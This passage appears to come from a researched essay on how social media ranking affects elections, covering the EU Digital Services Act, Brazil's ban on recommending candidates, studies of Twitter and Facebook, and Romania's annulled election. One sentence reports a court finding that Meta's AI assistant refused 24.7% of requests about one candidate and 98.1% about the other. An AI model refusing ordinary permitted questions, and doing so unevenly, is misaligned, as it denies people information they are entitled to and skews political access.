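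George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000 by an official margin of 537 votes out of almost six million. A net switch of 269 voters to Al Gore would have reversed the result. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's win in Brazil's 2022 runoff, by 1.8 percentage points, was also close but would have been much harder to overturn. According to a survey quoted in X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), about 16% of Brazilian internet users aged 16 and over use X daily, and 57% use Facebook. If voters use the platforms at the same rates, overturning a 1.8-point margin would take a net switch of 5.6% of X's daily users or 1.6% of Facebook's users. These figures exclude people who hear about posts second-hand.

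The effect of ranking on an election depends on the net shift in votes, which can be close to zero even when many people change their minds, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. If 40% of voters use a platform, and ranking moves 1% of them from B to A and 0.8% from A to B, the margin changes by 0.16 points, compared with 0.8 points from the shift towards A alone. Two platforms that lean in opposite directions may also offset each other, and a party that knows it is losing on one platform may spend more elsewhere.

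Even a consistent tilt rarely changes the result of a contest. If margins are spread evenly between a 20-point defeat and a 20-point victory for A, a shift of 0.8 points towards A changes the winner in 2% of contests (0.8/40). In a parliament with 500 single-member seats, that would be ten seats, which is occasionally enough to change the government. The scale argument is therefore stronger when a tilt affects many contests at once than when it affects only one.

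The calculation also assumes that all users are equally exposed. Ceren Budak and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a small group of people with strong motives to seek it out. Suppose that in an electorate of 10 million, 100,000 people see nearly all the false stories about candidate B, and 95,000 of them already support A. If the stories persuade a tenth of the other 5,000 to switch from B to A, A gains 500 votes and the margin moves by 0.01 percentage points. A shift that small could have decided the 2000 presidential vote in Florida, but almost no other election.

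This is a strong reply to the claim that false stories routinely swing elections. It is weaker against the claim about agendas, because ranking decides which subjects every user sees, not just those at the fringe. False stories can also do harm without changing how anyone votes. A thousand people who have read little for a year except claims that officials are stealing elections can threaten those officials. Budak and colleagues therefore want platforms to be held accountable for what happens among the most exposed users, and call for more research outside the United States and Western Europe.

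### Who may set the weights

The ranking weights on a large platform always reflect somebody's judgement about what matters, and other people can reasonably ask what entitles that person to make that judgement.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar treats this as a question about the power to govern, because algorithms now shape how people deal with one another and who is heard. Lazar argues that such power must serve justifiable ends, follow proper procedures and be held by someone with the authority to use it. A generous owner with excellent judgement, like a wise dictator, might meet the first requirement and still fail the other two.

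Owners can reply that they built the service, that they bear the loss if people leave, and that newspaper proprietors have always chosen their own front pages. But it is hard to leave a social network while one's friends and sources stay, and owners have political interests of their own. Outsiders also can't check what a platform shows people the way they can check a newspaper's front page, because they can't see everyone's feed.

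X's compliance plan for the Brazilian elections cites X's published code, where outsiders can check that no explicit factor promotes or suppresses political views. The plan rates as low the risk that X's recommender system amplifies harmful content, even before safeguards. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, thinks an owner no longer needs programmers to write a political preference into the code, because a model that has learned that anger holds attention will favour whoever provokes anger. Wiedemann is right that the absence of an explicit political factor is weak evidence about what a trained model favours. Wiedemann also describes X's feed as slanted to the right, which the code alone can't establish.

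Letting users set the weights themselves is appealing because they would consent to the trade-offs in their feeds. Owners would lose much of their power if users changed the settings, but hardly anyone adjusts such controls, so whoever sets the default would keep most of it. The externality would also remain, because someone who chooses a feed full of insults still votes in elections whose results affect everyone.

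Public rules have the advantage that legislators must answer to voters for them and courts can review them. But they also bring power over recommender systems closer to people who are standing for election and care a great deal about what voters see. The European Union and Brazil have tried quite different rules.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act mostly leaves the choice of weights to the companies and regulates how they make it. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer summarise the main provisions on recommender systems:

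| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Disclose the main parameters of its recommender systems in plain language |
| 34 | Assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks to civic discourse and elections |
| 35 | Take measures to reduce those risks |
| 38 | Offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling the user |

A company could comply with Articles 27 and 38 by explaining that it ranks by predicted replies and offering a chronological feed in a menu, without changing its default ranking. Most people stay with the default, and most participants in the 2023 experiment on X were already using it before the experiment began.

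Articles 34 and 35 could go much further. The Act lists the design of recommender systems among the factors companies must consider when they assess risks. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can therefore decide that a company has not done enough about its ranking, and so come close to judging the objective that the ranking optimizes.

The Commission was slow to use this power. The EU fined X about $140 million (SQ Magazine, 2026) over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but not over its ranking. The Commission has also opened a formal investigation into risks from X's use of Grok in the EU.

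On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed breaches the Act. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, this can damage people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the finding EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system.

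Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and TikTok's internal documents. They focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, so the case is about ranking rather than removing content. The Commission found that TikTok's measures to vary the feed were ineffective, and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. It wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. TikTok can contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

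The case concerns health, where a regulator's position is easier to defend than it would be on elections. The harm falls mainly on the user, psychologists can assess it, and few people would defend a feed that deepens a teenager's despair. No comparable agreement exists about what a healthy political feed looks like. The proposed remedy would also do less for politics. In the 2023 audit, ranking by stated preference probably made feeds more one-sided, and this kind of ranking does not account for effects on other people.

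According to Martin, Commission officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This is sensible, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking the Commission's work.

In September the Commission had proposed a KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Its effect would depend largely on how courts read "solely", since a score that gave engagement a weight of 0.99 and survey answers 0.01 would satisfy the literal wording but leave recommendations almost unchanged.

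### Brazil's ban on recommending candidates

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) both makes the rules for election campaigns and judges disputes about them. Its *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) resembles Articles 34 and 35. It requires platforms to assess their effect on the integrity of elections and to take preventive measures, including improvements to their recommender systems, against serious falsehoods. Another, much more direct TSE rule requires platforms to exclude candidates' profiles and posts from recommendations.

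X complied by adding code called Brazil2026ElectionFilter, which it switched on when the official campaign opened on 16 August 2026. According to The Brazilian Report, the filter keeps posts from candidates' registered accounts out of the For You feeds of people who do not follow them. Anyone can still find the posts on the candidates' profiles. The court thus excluded certain posts from the ranking in those feeds, rather than changing a weight in the ranking formula.

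The reason is that Brazilian electoral law treats campaign exposure as something to ration and account for. On this view, a recommendation is free airtime that a company gives out by a rule that only it controls. Candidates may still pay platforms to promote their posts if they identify themselves. But X bans political advertising in Brazil, so candidates on X can't use either recommendations or advertisements to reach people who don't follow them.

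A rule that treats all candidates alike can still affect them differently. Suppose an established politician reaches 5 million followers and another 5 million people through recommendations, while a newcomer reaches 200,000 followers and 1 million others. The politician's audience is about 8 times as large as the newcomer's. If the platform stops recommending any candidate's posts, it becomes 25 times as large. Recommendations are how unknown candidates get noticed, even though they may favour whoever provokes the most replies.

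The rule also proved hard to enforce. By 26 August X had breached it and updated its algorithm, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo para impedir que perfil de candidato* (2026). The court gave X 24 hours to explain its handling of more than 1,500 candidates' accounts (OECD, *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations*, 2026). X then complained of gaps in the rule and asked the court to suspend it (Jornal de Brasília, *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos*, 2026).

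One weakness of the rule was that it covered candidates but not their supporters. Lula's campaign suspected that his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, was avoiding the restrictions by publishing posts jointly with allies, and it asked the court to stop platforms from recommending two of those allies as well. The court refused, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE rejeita pedido de Lula para proibir plataformas de recomendar perfis* (2026). Extending the ban would have closed one loophole, but it would also have limited the reach of people who were not running against Lula, and it is hard to see where such a ban would stop.

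A case against Meta raised the opposite worry, that a platform might restrict too much. A coalition of parties complained that Meta had selectively limited the reach of posts by the coalition and its supporters. Richter (2026) reports in *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos* that one judge ordered Meta not to restrict the delivery of posts about the presidential candidates, and that the full court unanimously upheld the order on 16 October. Meta thus had to keep candidates' own accounts out of recommendations while treating all other content about them equally.

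After the runoff, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, the judge handling the case, voted to fine Meta 7.5 million reais for complying late and only in part. His opinion (TSE, *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*) reports that before Meta made corrections, its AI assistant had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% about the other. The opinion makes no finding that Meta intended to favour anyone, because the fast procedure left no room for expert evidence and could not establish intent.

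The judge had little evidence of whether Meta had distributed posts equally, beyond general assurances from the company. Meta supplied other information in a foreign language or only as totals. The court was partly responsible. While drafting the rules for 2026, it had dropped a requirement for external audits and replaced monthly reports with annual ones, according to The Brazilian Report. A duty to treat candidates equally is of limited use if nobody outside the company can measure whether it complies.

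### Free speech and public control

Sarah B. Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called X's Brazilian filter "censorship". Renata Gil, a judge who directs the TSE's international affairs, replied that the court had not asked X to remove any post, only to stop recommending candidates to people who had not chosen to follow them. Gil's distinction is valid, because a right to speak does not normally include a right to have a company recommend one's posts to strangers. But on a platform where most people read whatever the feed shows them, a speaker who is no longer recommended can lose most of their audience.

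Platforms and readers also have interests at stake. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that when a company chooses and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, the First Amendment protects this as expression. The Court left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Readers may want to discover candidates they have never heard of, and the Brazilian filter makes that harder.

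The more serious danger is that governments will use rules about ranking to protect themselves. Platforms told to reduce harm to "civic discourse" could demote threats against election workers, but they could also demote the government's angriest critics. *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo*, a Brazilian commentary on the TSE's rules for the 2024 local elections, warned that excluding profiles from recommendations could suppress content selectively and distort debate. It recommended that platforms exclude profiles only on a court's decision and that the exclusions end after the election.

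The strength of this argument depends on how much discretion a rule gives officials. Brazil's ban applies to every candidate and doesn't require anyone to judge the content of a post, so it is hard to use against one side. The EU's duty to reduce risks to elections leaves the ranking to companies but gives the Commission far more discretion. Requirements to publish weights, offer an alternative feed and let independent researchers test for unequal treatment carry the least risk of abuse, because they give officials no say over which posts rank highest. But they also leave the owner free to choose a ranking that makes the electorate worse informed, as long as the owner is open about it.

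## Studies of elections and whole electorates

Comparing whole counties or countries can reveal effects that experiments on individual users miss, such as users' influence on neighbours who don't use the platform. But most of these studies compare people or places that use social media more with others that use it less, so they measure the effect of the whole platform, of which ranking is only one part.

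Let R be an outcome, such as a candidate's vote share, when people use a platform with a ranked feed. Let C be the same outcome if the platform had a chronological feed, and N the outcome if the platform did not exist. Then

R − N = (R − C) + (C − N)

The first bracket is the effect of ranking, measured against a chronological feed. The second is the effect of everything else about the platform, including who uses it, what they post and what they would otherwise be doing. Suppose a platform with a chronological feed would lower a candidate's vote share by 3 percentage points, and ranking would raise it by 1. A study of the platform's spread would find a loss of 2 points, but it would be wrong to blame the algorithm for that loss, since ranking helped the candidate.

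### Twitter's spread across American counties

*The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) uses an accident of Twitter's early history, because a simple comparison of counties with many and few Twitter users would be misleading. The users were younger, more urban and more Democratic to begin with. In March 2007, Twitter promoted itself at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, and sign-ups surged. Counties where followers of the festival's account joined Twitter that month gained more users and still had more years later, probably because people are more likely to join a network their neighbours already use.

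The researchers controlled for festival followers who had joined Twitter before the event, since their counties had a similar interest in the festival but no surge. They then used the surge to predict each county's Twitter use and related only the predicted part to votes. This method, called instrumental variables, works if the surge affected votes only through Twitter. The surge was unrelated to counties' election results from 1924 until Twitter's launch, which supports that assumption.

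A 10% increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's share of the vote by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. If the same relationship holds for larger increases, doubling the number of users would have lowered his share by about 1.5 points. Fujiwara and colleagues found no detectable effect on earlier presidential elections or on races for Congress, including those held on the same days in 2016 and 2020. Survey data suggest that independents and moderates switched to Hillary Clinton in 2016. Trump's own tweets may have put them off, or other people's tweets about him, which were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican, may have persuaded them.

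The comparison depends on relatively few places. Of the 3,065 counties, 155 had festival followers who joined in March 2007, and another 20 had only followers who joined earlier. An unmeasured difference between these counties could distort the result, but only if it did not affect elections before 2016.

Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, the year the effect first appeared. But if ranking had helped Democrats in general, Republican candidates for Congress should have lost votes too, and they did not. Other evidence suggests that ranking favored the right. In 2020 it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in most of the countries Huszár and colleagues studied, and in 2023 switching on X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right. Trump would therefore probably have lost votes with a chronological feed as well, and might have lost more. The effect also depended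 on what people were posting before Elon Musk bought the platform, so it is a poor guide to X's effect today.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The 2020 project with Meta also tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook or Instagram. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to deactivate for the first week only. Because both groups left for that week, the comparison measured the effect of staying away for the other five.

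On a typical day, 15–20% of the people paid to stay off the platform still used it, compared with nearly 90% of the other participants. About a quarter of the time people saved by leaving Facebook went to other social media and news apps.

Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 SD and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090 SD, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Neither significantly affected turnout, and the margins of error exclude a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news (−0.098 SD). They may also have been better at recognising false stories, but that result (0.042 SD) was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

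Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook (95% interval −0.062 to 0.000) and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram, but neither change met the study's threshold for significance. People who left Facebook also shifted against Trump by the equivalent of 1.16 points of the two-party vote, which came close to the threshold but did not meet it. If that shift is real, using Facebook helped Trump in 2020 while using Twitter hurt him, so the effect of social media on an election can depend on the platform.

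Leaving Facebook removes both bracketed terms in the formula above, while the chronological-feed experiment, which ran on the same platform during the same campaign, removed only the first. That experiment put the effect of ranking on affective polarisation within about 0.03 SD of zero. Ranking could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the small fall in polarisation among people who left. Its effect could even be larger than that of the whole platform if something else about Facebook, such as contact with friends of the other party, partly offset it.

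The small effects may also be specific to the period. Allcott and colleagues note that an earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 SD. In 2020 they could rule out a change of more than 0.04 SD, perhaps because people were hearing about the presidential race elsewhere. The participants were also unusual, since only about one in 500 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main sample.

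For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for six weeks before the 2020 election. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements had gone to the party's own supporters, and fundraising advertisements were the most common kind. Platforms often choose advertisements with a separate system, so this result provides little evidence about the effects of the objective used to rank ordinary posts.

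These results from 2020 took between three and a half and more than five years to appear. Comparable work on the American midterms of November 2026 would need official voting records and is very unlikely to be finished yet.

### A voting message above the feed

On 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, Facebook showed a reminder to vote to almost every adult American who logged in. Bond, Fariss and colleagues divided users at random into three groups for *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). About 60 million saw a message at the top of the feed with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

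Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message. The message without pictures had no effect. A person's likelihood of voting also rose by 0.224 percentage points for each close friend who had received the message with pictures. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through close friends, a total of about 0.14% of the voting-age population.

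An effect of 0.39 points is far too small for the deactivation experiment to detect, so this result does not conflict with that experiment's finding that leaving Facebook did not change turnout. The estimate draws on millions of voting records but still has a standard error of 0.17 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

The reminder appeared above the feed, so no ranking score determined who saw it. However, users could also see posts in their feeds about friends who had clicked the button, and the 2010 experiment could not separate the effects of the reminder and the posts. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) separated them in the 2012 presidential election. Together, the reminder and the posts raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44). The estimates were 0.12 points for the reminder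 alone and 0.10 for the posts alone, neither statistically significant. Only the reminder had a detectable effect on close friends.

A ranking objective could affect only the posts about friends, by giving civic posts more or less weight. On these estimates, showing those posts could plausibly have raised turnout by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. The reminder itself would work with any feed. A company could change the result of a close election by showing the reminder only to one party's supporters, without changing its ranking, and an audit of the feed's weights would not reveal this.

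### Polarisation across countries and age groups

If social media were the main cause of affective polarisation, polarisation should have risen in most countries where people use social media. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined 149 surveys from 12 wealthy democracies, with data for most countries going back to the 1980s or earlier. They converted every answer to the feeling thermometer's scale of 0 to 100 and gave larger parties more weight when there were several other parties. In the United States, the average gap rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

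The table gives the trend in points per decade.

| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Switzerland | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| France | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 1.5 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| New Zealand | 1.4 | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | 6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | 0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
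| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period, polarisation rose in six countries and fell in six. Germans and Britons use many of the same platforms as Americans, with posts ranked in much the same way, so ranking by engagement alone cannot be enough to make a country more polarised. Boxell and colleagues also found no significant link between how fast polarisation grew in a country and how fast its people turned to online news. The clearest link was with polarisation among political elites, though elites may follow voters as well as lead them.

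The last two columns, however, show that the trend was more positive after 2000 than before in 11 of the 12 countries, all except Switzerland. A cause common to many countries, such as the internet, could explain this. But several countries have only three or four surveys after 2000, and only the American rise and the German fall in that period are statistically significant. The split at 2000 is also too early to test the effect of ranking, which most social media platforms adopted in the 2010s.

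The case against the internet as the cause has also weakened. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered nine countries, Boxell and colleagues judged the trends "less consistent" with universal changes such as the arrival of the internet. In the published version, they say it is hard to draw firm conclusions about causes from 12 countries.

A 2017 study by the same three economists compared age groups within the United States. Polarisation had grown more among people over 65 than among people aged 18 to 39, although older people were much less likely to use the internet and social media. This is hard to explain if people become polarised mainly through their own feeds. It is easier to explain if television and politicians pass on what they pick up online, because ranking could then affect older people who have no account. Neither of the economists' comparisons varies the objective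 used to rank posts, so they are evidence against large direct effects of social media in general, whatever the ranking.

### What 496 studies found about digital media and democracy

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, found 496 relevant articles published up to September 2021. They classified each reported link between digital media use and a political outcome as good or bad for democracy, counting more participation as good, for example, and more hatred as bad.

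Most studies linked digital media to higher participation and, less consistently, to better political knowledge and more varied news. Most also linked it to lower trust in institutions and to more polarisation, populism and hate. The beneficial links were most common in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the harmful ones in Europe and the United States, plausibly because the internet adds more where older media are weak or controlled by the government. In Malaysia, for instance, internet access reduced support for an authoritarian government. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not classify lower trust in government as beneficial or harmful in authoritarian countries, because it may be a step towards freedom there even if it is a danger in an established democracy.

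Nearly all the studies were correlational, and a correlation between Facebook use and distrust could arise because distrustful people spend more time on Facebook. Only 24 articles used methods that can identify a cause, such as field experiments or instrumental variables. These mostly found effects in the same direction as the correlations, including on polarisation and trust. However, the review counts only the direction of each effect, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Its search also ended before the 2020 experiments with Meta appeared, so it omits their several precise near-zero results on polarisation.

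Some of the balance between beneficial and harmful findings may come from which results researchers publish. For outcomes such as participation, trust and knowledge, 76% of the links (103 of 136) were beneficial in studies without open data, compared with 58% (19 of 33) in studies with open data.

Almost all of these studies measure the effects of internet access or platform use, so they do not separate the effects of good objectives from those of bad ones. Two experiments come closer because they changed what people saw. Exposing Twitter users to opposing opinions increased polarisation, while exposing Facebook users to news outlets from the other side reduced dislike of opponents. An objective that gives weight to "opposing views" could therefore do harm if it does not distinguish a politician's attack from a newspaper report.

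### Romania's annulled election

The pro-Russian, far-right candidate Călin Georgescu came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, ruling that "multiple irregularities and violations of electoral legislation" had marred the process (Fortune, 2024). Romanian intelligence files released before the ruling alleged cyberattacks and "massive" promotion on social media, and contained allegations against Russia. According to ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*, the files described payments worth $381,000 to TikTok influencers who promoted Georgescu.

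The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act on 17 December, partly on the basis of those files. It set out to examine TikTok's policy on political advertisements and paid political content, and whether the company had managed the risk that coordinated fake activity or automation would manipulate its recommender system (The Diplomat Bucharest, 2024). TikTok replied that it had protected the integrity of its platform through more than 150 elections and had given the Commission extensive information. It also said that it strictly prohibits attempts to manipulate its systems, according to OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections*.

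Ranking plays a different part in each of these allegations. An influencer paid to praise a candidate reaches her followers under any feed, including a chronological one. Fake accounts that like and comment on a video depend much more on the ranking objective, because a system that ranks by engagement may count their activity as real interest and show the video to real people. Georgescu's videos could also have spread because many Romanians wanted to watch them, in which case ranking by engagement would have amplified them without any manipulation.

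Two years later, the Commission had not published a finding on which of these happened, or to what extent. In January 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, confirmed that the investigation was still open (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026). TikTok had meanwhile taken steps to detect and label political accounts better. In September Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy, said the Commission must publish its results (Digi24, *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor*, 2026). In October the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). In November it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed, but this concerned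 mental health and did not settle the Romanian case.

The court's ruling does not establish how many votes a recommender system moved, because it concerns whether a campaign broke the law. The alleged payments alone seem too small to explain the result. A Cato Institute brief on the American advertising experiment puts the gain from $1,000 of extra spending at no more than 30 net votes. At that rate, the alleged $381,000 would gain about 11,000 votes, and Georgescu received more than two million. The comparison is very rough, since Romanian influencers may be cheaper and more persuasive than American advertisements, and the real spending may have been higher. It also does not show whether the rest of his votes came from fake engagement, TikTok's ordinary ranking or support that had little to do with TikTok.

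To separate these, investigators would need TikTok's records of how each viewer came to see each video. They could remove the likes and comments of accounts they judged to be fake, run the ranking again and compare the audiences. That would give an estimate of views, but they would still have to find out how many viewers changed their vote. Some of the records may be missing. *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* (Lupu, 2026) reports that the Romanian authorities asked the Commission for help with social networks only after the first round. According to the DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on 5 December, eleven days after that round.
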